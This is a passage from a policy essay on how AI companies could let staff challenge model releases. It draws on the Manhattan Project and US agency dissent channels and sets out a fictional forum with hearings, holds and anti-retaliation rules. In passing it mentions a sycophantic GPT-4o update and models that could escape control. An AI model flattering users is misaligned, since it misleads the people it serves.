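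A model cannot be recalled once a company has published its weights, just as a bomb cannot be recalled once dropped. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update after a few days, but this does not undo harm already done. So the argument that dissent must come before the decision is strongest for published weights and for models that could escape control or help someone build a weapon.

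The two situations differ most in how the rules can be enforced. Groves could threaten Szilard with a criminal charge. An AI company can dismiss an employee, sue her for breach of contract, or report the theft of a trade secret to the police, but it cannot have her imprisoned for arguing.

An AI lab employee who disagrees can also leave and explain why. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He agreed to let colleagues think he was leaving for personal reasons. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, he said publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. OpenAI once made speaking out harder with exit agreements that barred criticism and put vested equity at risk, but it dropped both terms in 2024 after public criticism.

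Commercial rivals also differ from a wartime enemy. Employees of competing labs have signed the same letters, and one government can regulate several competitors at once, whereas Chicago physicists could not have negotiated a joint delay with colleagues in Berlin. The difference is smaller when the rival is a company in a hostile country, which may be why people who favour speed often mention China.

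War also has an end. Price shut down voluntary press censorship in August 1945, within a day of Japan's surrender. The atomic scientists had to wait longer. The Manhattan District wrote to Szilard that the end of hostilities did not change the limits on what he could disclose. AI companies have no equivalent of the surrender, because there will always be another model to launch and another competitor to beat. Restrictions that executives describe as temporary may therefore never lapse unless those executives set an end date.

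Finally, an elected government decided to use the bomb. Truman had become president when Roosevelt died, but voters had elected him vice president and could remove him in 1948. The panel was therefore deferring to political leaders who had a democratic claim to decide. An employee who defers to an AI company's chief executive has no such reason, because the public didn't elect the chief executive. Hearing the employee's dissent may improve the decision, but it doesn't give the public a say in it, since she wasn't elected either.

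### Whether employers govern

The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law", and in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) the Supreme Court confirmed that the amendment's free speech clause does not bind private organisations. If an AI company deletes an employee's post, calling it censorship therefore does not change her legal position.

The philosophical arguments for free speech also apply outside government. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion people want to silence may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for what they believe. All three arguments apply to a release meeting, and the experiments on dissent in small groups fit the last one fairly well. Mill also worried about private pressure, and wrote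 that people "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread".

Mill was thinking of a society that can argue for generations, however, while a company often has to decide within days. People who join a company also agree to pursue its aims, and are usually free to express their other opinions elsewhere. But an engineer whose objection rests on confidential test results can't make her case in a newspaper without revealing them, so if the company stops her from making it internally, she can't make it anywhere. Staff therefore have a stronger claim to speak freely inside a company when it restricts more of what they may say outside.

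Elizabeth Anderson goes further in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that a government is private when those it rules have no standing to hold it to account. By this definition, most American employers are private governments. They can regulate what workers say and wear, and sometimes how they behave at home. She also argues that early defenders of the free market expected it to make most people self-employed, and that Americans still talk about markets as though it had. She favours giving workers some basic rights and a voice in how firms are run, and points to Germany, where employees elect some company directors.

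Two of the replies printed in Anderson's book are relevant to AI labs. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for workers limits how badly employers can treat them, and that some restrictions on speech protect other employees. The philosopher Niko Kolodny asks what is distinctively wrong with being governed at work, when workers can leave a job much more easily than citizens can leave a country. Anderson answers that a person who can only exchange one dictatorship for another is still not free.

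The replies to Anderson are strongest for people like AI researchers, who are well paid and sought after by rival companies. Her account fits a warehouse worker much better. But a researcher's ability to leave mainly protects the researcher. When someone resigns over a dangerous release, the company loses a critic and may still release the model. The researcher's next employer may also make the same argument about competition.

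Anderson's case and the case for a dissent forum are also partly independent. She is concerned with workers' freedom from arbitrary rule, whereas a release mainly endangers people outside the company. Someone could accept her whole argument and conclude that staff should help set their working conditions but have no special say over release dates. A person who rejects her argument and regards an AI company as an ordinary business could still want executives to hear from the people who ran the tests.

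### What follows for AI companies

Groves had a security reason to keep the petition from people without clearance, but not from Stimson or Truman, who already knew about the bomb. Daniels had shown that even a poll could be done securely by having the papers marked secret, delivered by hand and then destroyed. Similarly, an AI company may be right to keep an objection off a company-wide channel if it describes a dangerous capability, but that does not justify keeping it from directors who are entitled to see the test results. Groves was also a bad choice to deliver the petition, because it opposed the purpose of the project he ran.

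Bard's memorandum suggests that the United States would have bombed Hiroshima even if Truman had read the petition, since it came from a member of the Interim Committee and reached Stimson promptly, yet did not stop the bombing. The history also doesn't show that dissenting experts are usually right, since the Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves and the panel that rejected their report included equally eminent physicists.

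The comparison doesn't help executives much either. Wartime governments claimed unusual powers because they faced an armed enemy, and those in Britain and the United States still had to tolerate attacks from newspapers and legislators. A company facing commercial competitors has a weaker case for demanding silence. It can reasonably protect model weights, security weaknesses and instructions for causing harm, as Price protected the sailing dates of ships. An employee's opinion that a launch is reckless is not that kind of information, even if it would embarrass the company.

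A state-run AI project would resemble the Manhattan Project much more closely. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted and supported a government-led effort to build superintelligence, with the core researchers working at a secure site. They would need security clearances and could face prison for disclosing classified information. They would also be working under an elected president and competing with a foreign state. If they worked directly for the government, the Constitution would bind their employer, but it might not help them much. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a prosecutor claimed his office had punished him for a memorandum questioning the basis for a search warrant. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, which would probably include a safety tester's warning about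 a model.

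## What the cases share, and a forum built from them

Three AI companies, three US agencies and the wartime bomb project gave people very different rights to challenge a decision, at least on paper.

| Case | Decisions open to challenge | When | Who sees the evidence | Who must reply, and by when | Independent review | Can a dissent delay the decision? | Protection for the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
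| Google's staff forums | Any company activity, if staff stay civil | Whenever staff hear of it, often late | Executives; staff see what colleagues post | Nobody | None | No | General policies against retaliation |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Any product, model or service that could cause harm | Any time | Staff may request a summary of test results | Compliance, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons | None outside the company | No | Ban on retaliation; anonymous line |
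| Anthropic's reporting policy and staff comments | Breaches of the safety framework; flaws in draft risk reports | Any time for breaches; before approval for reports | At least 200 staff see the full risk report | Nobody has to answer comments | Board sees reports and comments, usually afterwards | No | Ban on retaliation; anonymous service |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Draft documents and established positions | Before signing (non-concurrence) or after (DPO) | Panel reads the records; staff can read closed cases | Deciding official; target of 11 to 21 business days for a DPO | Panel of three, one from the dissenter's list | A DPO suspends nothing; managers see a non-concurrence before they sign | Inspector general; Office of Special Counsel |
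| State Department's Dissent Channel | Substantive foreign policy | Any time | A few senior officials see the message | Head of Policy Planning; normally 30 to 60 working days | Open Forum chair checks the reply | No | Secrecy of names; inspector general |
| NASA's formal dissent | Decisions important enough for higher management | Any time, including hours before a launch | Both sides write down the facts together | Next level of management, in writing | Technical authorities outside the project | Technical authorities can refuse to accept a risk to people | Separate funding and reporting line for technical authorities |
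| Manhattan Project | None formally | Before use, for the few who knew | People whose tasks required it | Nobody | None; the scientific panel's members worked on the bomb | No | None |

Unlike the AI companies, the agencies require an official to answer a dissenter. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic may take her argument as far as the board and still never learn why executives rejected it. But the agencies' timetables, apart from NASA's urgent procedure, would be too slow for most model releases.

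Objectors also tended to lack evidence that someone else had or could have obtained. This was true of the Challenger engineers, the diplomats in Dacca and the Chicago scientists. Google's critics in 2018 needed such evidence less because they objected to the purpose of Project Maven.

Few objections changed the mind of a leader who had already committed to a course. Nixon kept supporting Pakistan, Rubio continued to dismantle USAID, and Google signed its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Dissent seems to have had more effect when staff had bargaining power, as at Google in 2018, or when managers were still deciding, as when NASA spent a summer debating Starliner. Most of these disputes are famous, and quiet successes rarely reach the press, so dissent probably succeeds more often than it did in these cases.

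Protection was weakest for people who had displeased someone at the top, and some staff were afraid even where the rules were good, as at the nuclear regulator.

Independent ratings of the companies' policies show some of the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored nine AI companies' whistleblowing policies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them taken from international standards and the EU directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and the other five each averaged 1.0 or less. Only Google got any points for letting people appeal an outcome. All nine got zero for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

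All four leaders had improved since the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Meta the most, from a score of 2.2. But the scores mainly measure what companies have written down or told the institute. Google's score depends heavily on its own survey answers because it has not published a DeepMind policy. OpenAI received full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although its deadlines cover misconduct and not safety concerns. The institute says Meta undermines its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. None of the 29 items covers whether staff can argue about a release before it happens.

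A forum can require a chief executive who rejects a specific argument to do so in writing, before the release and with the board informed, though it can't force a determined one to change course. It can also give someone other than the chief executive the power to review how the company treats the people who objected.

### A release at a company of 3,000 people

Ardley, a fictional AI developer with 3,000 employees, plans to release a model called A4 on Tuesday 23 March 2027. All figures about Ardley and A4 are also fictional.

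| Date in March 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 | The release team opens the risk summary to 600 cleared staff |
| Monday 1 to Monday 8 | Staff file objections, signed or anonymous |
| Tuesday 9 | A secretary groups the objections by claim, and the objectors choose a panel member |
| Wednesday 10 | Testers and objectors write down what they agree on and what they dispute |
| Thursday 11 | Hearing |
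| Friday 12 to Tuesday 16 | The panel questions people and asks for quick tests |
| Wednesday 17 | The panel reports |
| Friday 19 | The executive responsible for the release replies in writing |
| Monday 22 | Objectors who still disagree file a minority statement |
| Tuesday 23 | Release, or the start of a hold |
| Tuesday 30 | Latest end of a hold, unless the board extends it |

Three weeks is a long time in an industry that releases models every few weeks, but most of this work can run alongside the final engineering. Ardley opens a draft summary on 1 March, marks the tests that are still running and adds results as they arrive. If it waited until staff had finished every test, objectors would see a complete summary but might have only a day or two to read it.

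The full calendar applies to new models, wider access, new uses such as military work, and changes to the safety framework. It also applies before most employees start using a model internally. This slows research, but the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes broad. For small updates, Ardley gives two days' notice and accepts only urgent objections. It doesn't exempt small updates altogether, although that would be simpler, because the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update.

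### Opening the evidence and filing an objection

The risk summary covers the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the tests that nobody ran. The 2,400 employees without clearance see a shorter version and can also object. If everyone could read the full version, someone in customer support might spot a problem that no tester had thought of. But a leak would be more likely, and so would insider trading if Ardley were a public company.

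AIWI identified 16 cases in about a year in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns to journalists anonymously. It describes the internal channels in five of those cases as missing, inadequate or part of the problem, although it relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. A working forum might therefore prevent some leaks, but some people will still leak.

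Ardley should decide how it will respond to a leak before one happens. It can investigate the source and restrict the most sensitive annexes, but it should commit to keeping the forum open. Otherwise one leaker, or an executive looking for an excuse, could end the forum for everyone, much as leaks gave Google a reason to cut back its all-hands meetings.

An objection can be two pages long. It names the decision, the harm the writer expects and, if possible, a test that would settle the question. Ardley doesn't require data. Requiring it would reduce the number of weak objections but also exclude people like the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off. Signed objections go automatically to a manager who can act on them, which improves the writer's chance of protection under California's SB 53.

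The nuclear regulator and the State Department do not take fully anonymous dissents. There is a good case for doing the same, because a panel can question a named person and people take more care over something they sign. Ardley still accepts anonymous objections because some staff would otherwise stay silent. An outside service receives these objections and lets the panel send questions back without learning who wrote them.

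Ardley should admit that this protection is limited, because the details of an objection may still reveal its author. AIWI also lists a February 2026 disclosure that OpenAI's security team had used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. Ardley bans any attempt to identify an anonymous objector, including attempts that use its own models.

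A colleague may file an objection on someone else's behalf. In Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, the accounting researcher Kyle Welch says managers were 48% more likely to substantiate secondhand hotline reports than firsthand ones. He suggests that witnesses may be too afraid to report, or that people pass on a secondhand story only when it is serious. Those reports concerned misconduct, so the figure may not carry over to arguments about a model.

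### The hearing and the written reply

The secretary, who doesn't work for the product team, groups the objections by claim, so the panel considers an argument once even if 40 people make it. This should discourage factions. If signatures counted, employees who oppose every release and employees who want to launch would both start recruiting supporters, and the hearing could become a contest over which side has more.

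Ardley could also poll its staff, which would tell executives how widely people share a worry. But a poll is useful only if its options are well chosen, as the Chicago scientists' vote of 1945 showed, and many of the voters at an AI company own shares that may gain from a successful launch. A single tester with a good argument should be able to prevail over both the executives and the voters.

The testers, the objectors, the panel and the responsible executive attend the hearing. The executive asks questions but gives no opinion, so that junior staff don't have to contradict it. An anonymous objector can ask a colleague to speak for her. The hearing is a meeting because the person who ran a test can then clear up a misunderstanding quickly, and neither side can ignore an awkward question as easily as in writing. A written exchange would leave a better record and spare people the discomfort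 of criticising a superior in public.

The panel has three members, none of whom works on A4. The objectors choose one, the responsible executive chooses another, and the board's safety committee appoints the chair. If the objectors can't agree, they vote through the anonymous service. Ardley could hand the whole review to a third-party assessor such as METR, whose staff don't depend on Ardley for promotion, but outsiders would have only a few days to learn what Ardley's specialists already know. As a reasonable compromise, the board could appoint an assessor's employee as chair.

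On 19 March the executive must reply to each claim, saying what she accepts, what she will change and why she rejects the rest. She also names a result that, if it appeared after the launch, would show she was wrong. The panel could write the reply faster, and probably better, but then the executive could approve the release without engaging with the argument.

Executives could still hold the hearing for show, then launch on the planned date with a reply that doesn't address the objections. The board's committee therefore reads the objections alongside the answers and can send an inadequate reply back within a day. It will sometimes be too busy or too friendly with the executives to do this well. The best evidence that a forum influences decisions is a launch that changed because of it.

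Staff could also abuse the forum by raising the same complaint about a danger threshold at every launch. Once an executive has properly answered a complaint, it stays closed until someone brings new evidence, and the chair decides what counts as new. Banning repeat complaints permanently would save more time, but it would reward an executive for giving one poor answer early. At Ardley, each answer expires after a year, or sooner if the company builds a much more capable model.

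Objectors who remain unconvinced can write a minority statement, which Ardley keeps with the decision. The board receives it before the launch, and any outside assessor may read it. A lawyer might advise Ardley to keep no such statement, because people harmed by A4 could use it in court. That risk is real, though a record of careful answers could help the company's defence. If the lawyers expect the file to look terrible after an accident, the board has more reason to read it before the launch.

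### What a hold costs

On Thursday 18 March, five days before the launch, an engineer finds that the testers ran A4's cyber tests without customers' software tools. The ordinary deadline for objections has passed, but Ardley has an urgent procedure for this situation. The engineer and the testers agree on a one-page summary by Friday. The panel meets on Monday and learns that repeating the tests with the tools would take two days.

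Two of the three panel members can impose a hold of up to seven days if they think the possible harm is serious and the time would be useful. A hold also starts automatically if the executive misses the reply deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, similarly ranks a right to escalate after a missed deadline above a deadline alone.

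Only the chief executive, the chief safety officer or the board's committee can lift the hold early, not the head of product, and they must give written reasons. The institute's 2026 index goes further and recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would protect safety decisions from commercial pressure more reliably, but it would give the final say to people who are not responsible for the rest of the company. An alternative is to have no hold, as at the nuclear regulator and the State Department. But those agencies can often correct a policy later, whereas a company can't undo some releases.

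A simple calculation shows when a hold is worthwhile. Suppose it lasts *d* days and each day costs *C*. Let *p* be the chance that the objection is right, and *H* the harm that the hold would avert if it is. The hold pays if

*pH* > *dC*.

Suppose each day of delay costs Ardley $3 million in lost sales and idle staff, so a full seven-day hold costs $21 million. If the hold would avert $420 million of harm when the objection is right, it is worth its cost as long as the objection has more than a 5% chance of being right, so Ardley can tolerate many false alarms.

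| Share of holds that are false alarms | Chance that the objection is right | Expected harm averted | Cost of the hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $210 million | $21 million | Gain of $189 million |
| 80% | 20% | $84 million | $21 million | Gain of $63 million |
| 95% | 5% | $21 million | $21 million | Break-even |
| 98% | 2% | $8.4 million | $21 million | Loss of $12.6 million |

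The engineer needs only a two-day hold, which costs $6 million. The hold is worth that if the chance that she is right exceeds about 1.4%, assuming the new test would catch the problem. If the test would catch it only half the time, the expected benefit halves, so the necessary chance doubles.

Nobody knows how often objections to AI releases are right. The closest general figure comes from TechTarget's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025), which summarises data on 2.15 million reports from 4,077 organisations and gives a record substantiation rate of 46% in 2024. But an objection to a release is a prediction, which is usually harder to verify than an allegation of theft.

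If most objections are wrong, the panel's screening becomes essential, but even a fairly unreliable panel can turn a large loss into a gain. Suppose that only 20 out of 1,000 objections are right. If Ardley imposed a seven-day hold for every objection, it would spend $21 billion to avert $8.4 billion of harm. If the panel instead imposed a hold for 80% of the right objections and 10% of the wrong ones, there would be 114 holds, 16 of them justified, and Ardley would spend about $2.4 billion to avert $6.7 billion of harm.

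The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Ardley pays for the delay, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the $420 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, an executive who counted only the company's losses would want at least a 50% chance that the objection was right before approving a hold. This is the main reason not to let the product team decide on holds.

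A seven-day hold may not be worth it for a smaller danger that Ardley could quickly reverse. If the hold would avert only $30 million of harm, it would be justified only if the objection had at least a 70% chance of being right. For a one-day hold, a 10% chance would be enough.

*H* includes only the harm that the hold itself would avert. If an objector could count the millions of people A4 might kill, almost any probability would satisfy the inequality, and Ardley might never release anything. A hold prevents very little, however terrible the danger, if nobody has a test to run or a safeguard to add and Ardley will release the same model a week later. Someone who thinks Ardley should never release A4 needs to persuade the board, because a short hold can't settle whether to release it at all.

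Competitors won't stop while Ardley waits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. If a rival's launch doubled Ardley's daily cost to $6 million, a seven-day hold would be justified only if the objection had at least a 10% chance of being right. That would rule out some holds, but not all. Ardley also allows only one hold per release unless the board approves another, so opponents of A4 can't delay it indefinitely with repeated week-long holds.

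### Protecting the people who objected

If Ardley dismisses an employee, for any reason, it gives her a letter within five working days stating which rule she broke and what the evidence is. The letter could leak or help a lawsuit, but Ardley can leave out a colleague's name or the details of a secret. The letter gives the employee a specific accusation to answer, which the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they never received in writing.

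For 18 months after an objection, Ardley also needs an outside lawyer's review before it can dismiss or demote the objector, cut her pay or access, or move her to other work against her wishes. If it suspects her of stealing secrets, it can suspend her on full pay during the review. The lawyer reads the whole file and checks how Ardley treated other employees who did the same thing. If Ardley would not have acted without the objection, it must drop the measure. The board's committee chooses the lawyer from a list that elected staff representatives have approved. An anonymous objector can use the outside service to prove to the lawyer alone that she wrote the objection.

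Ardley could review only the cases in which somebody complains, which would take much less work and would not delay ordinary reorganisations. But people who fear being seen as troublemakers may not complain, and retaliation can be subtle. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* quotes an insider who said to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" after using official channels.

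An employee with poor appraisals might file an objection just to make herself harder to dismiss. She would gain little, because the review doesn't give her immunity and Ardley could show the lawyer the earlier appraisals.

The fear of losing money can silence people as effectively as a threat of dismissal. AIWI says that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Employees whom a company can dismiss at will may also lose lucrative future payouts, as Transformer points out about OpenAI. Ardley never cancels vested shares. An objector's unvested shares continue to vest during the lawyer's review, and she keeps her full grant if the lawyer finds retaliation. A fixed cash payment would be simpler and would not depend on the share price, but it might be worth far less.

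Ardley's one-page rules for talking to assessors list the assessors, the subjects staff may discuss and the messaging apps staff may use. Any employee can speak to an assessor about safety in confidence, as long as she doesn't hand over model weights, customer data or other listed secrets. Ardley can't punish her for a conversation that follows the rules. OpenAI's stricter terms for Apollo Research protect secrets better but give critics less privacy.

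All these protections belong in the employment contract, because a policy usually gives an employee nothing to enforce in court. Ardley could revise a policy more easily than a contract, though, which would be useful while it was learning to run the forum.

### How to judge the forum

The best data on internal reporting suggest that a small number of objections is not a sign that all is well. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They judged how actively each company used its reporting system by the number of reports, the information in them and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

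*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, with data on over 900 companies. Companies whose use of internal reporting systems was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies vary) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no evidence that companies with active systems had more employees reporting to regulators.

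These associations don't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most also tended to be more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies, those with weaker governance used them less. Good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Still, if more reports just meant more problems, these companies should have had more lawsuits. The reports covered matters such as theft, harassment and accounting, so the study is weak evidence that arguing about a release makes it safer, but it is better evidence against treating a lack of reports as success. Welch told Corporate Board Member that a company can easily reduce its reports by changing the hotline's number and not telling anybody.

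Ardley has about as many employees as the nuclear regulator, where staff use the formal procedures around ten times a year or less. If Ardley's staff filed nothing during several major releases, the board should ask why. An anonymous survey would help. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff in such a survey should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The nuclear regulator scored 68% on a similar question in 2015, just below that standard.

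The most useful measure of speed is the share of objectors who receive a full answer before the launch, because an average response time could hide a reply that came too late. Ardley should also report its longest delay and how often the board sent a reply back.

The number of changed decisions is harder to interpret. If the forum doesn't change a date, a safeguard or a test in ten releases, it is probably there for show. If it changes every release, the teams preparing them may be relying on objectors to do their work. Ardley can learn more by checking whether objectors' predictions come true. The engineer predicted that A4's scores would rise with the tools, and the repeated test showed whether she was right. After a few years, the company would have its own estimate of how often objections are right and could use it to replace the guesses in the hold calculation.

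Employees deciding whether to object will probably care most about what happened to earlier objectors' careers. The outside lawyer should compare objectors' pay, promotions and departures over three years with those of similar colleagues. With perhaps ten objectors a year, the comparison will be statistically weak, so the lawyer should also interview the people who left.

Public cases give only a rough idea of what happens to people who speak up. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one still works for the company he criticised, and another won two court cases but remains unemployed. AIWI says that all six tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed in every case. But it chose these cases from more than 70, and these people became known because they went public,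 so outcomes for an ordinary objector could be quite different.

Outsiders can't yet compare AI companies on any of these measures. In July 2025 AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign that asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full, and then to publish results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how much employees trust the system. The campaign has more than 35 signatories, including Transparency International and Daniel Kokotajlo. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* argues that these policies contain no trade secrets and that publishing them lets employees compare companies before choosing a job. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

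The campaign has made some progress on policies. When it began, OpenAI was the only one of its six target companies with a published policy, and Anthropic published one that December. AIWI judged that OpenAI's January 2026 revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already working on the revision when it received them. The campaign has achieved almost nothing on results. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings, all nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, whereas the institute praises large companies including Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen for being open about theirs.

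A company as small as Ardley has one good reason to be cautious about what it publishes. If it reported that staff had filed two objections in a quarter and that one objector had since left, many employees could guess who the objector was. It could avoid this by publishing three-year totals and having the outside lawyer confirm them.
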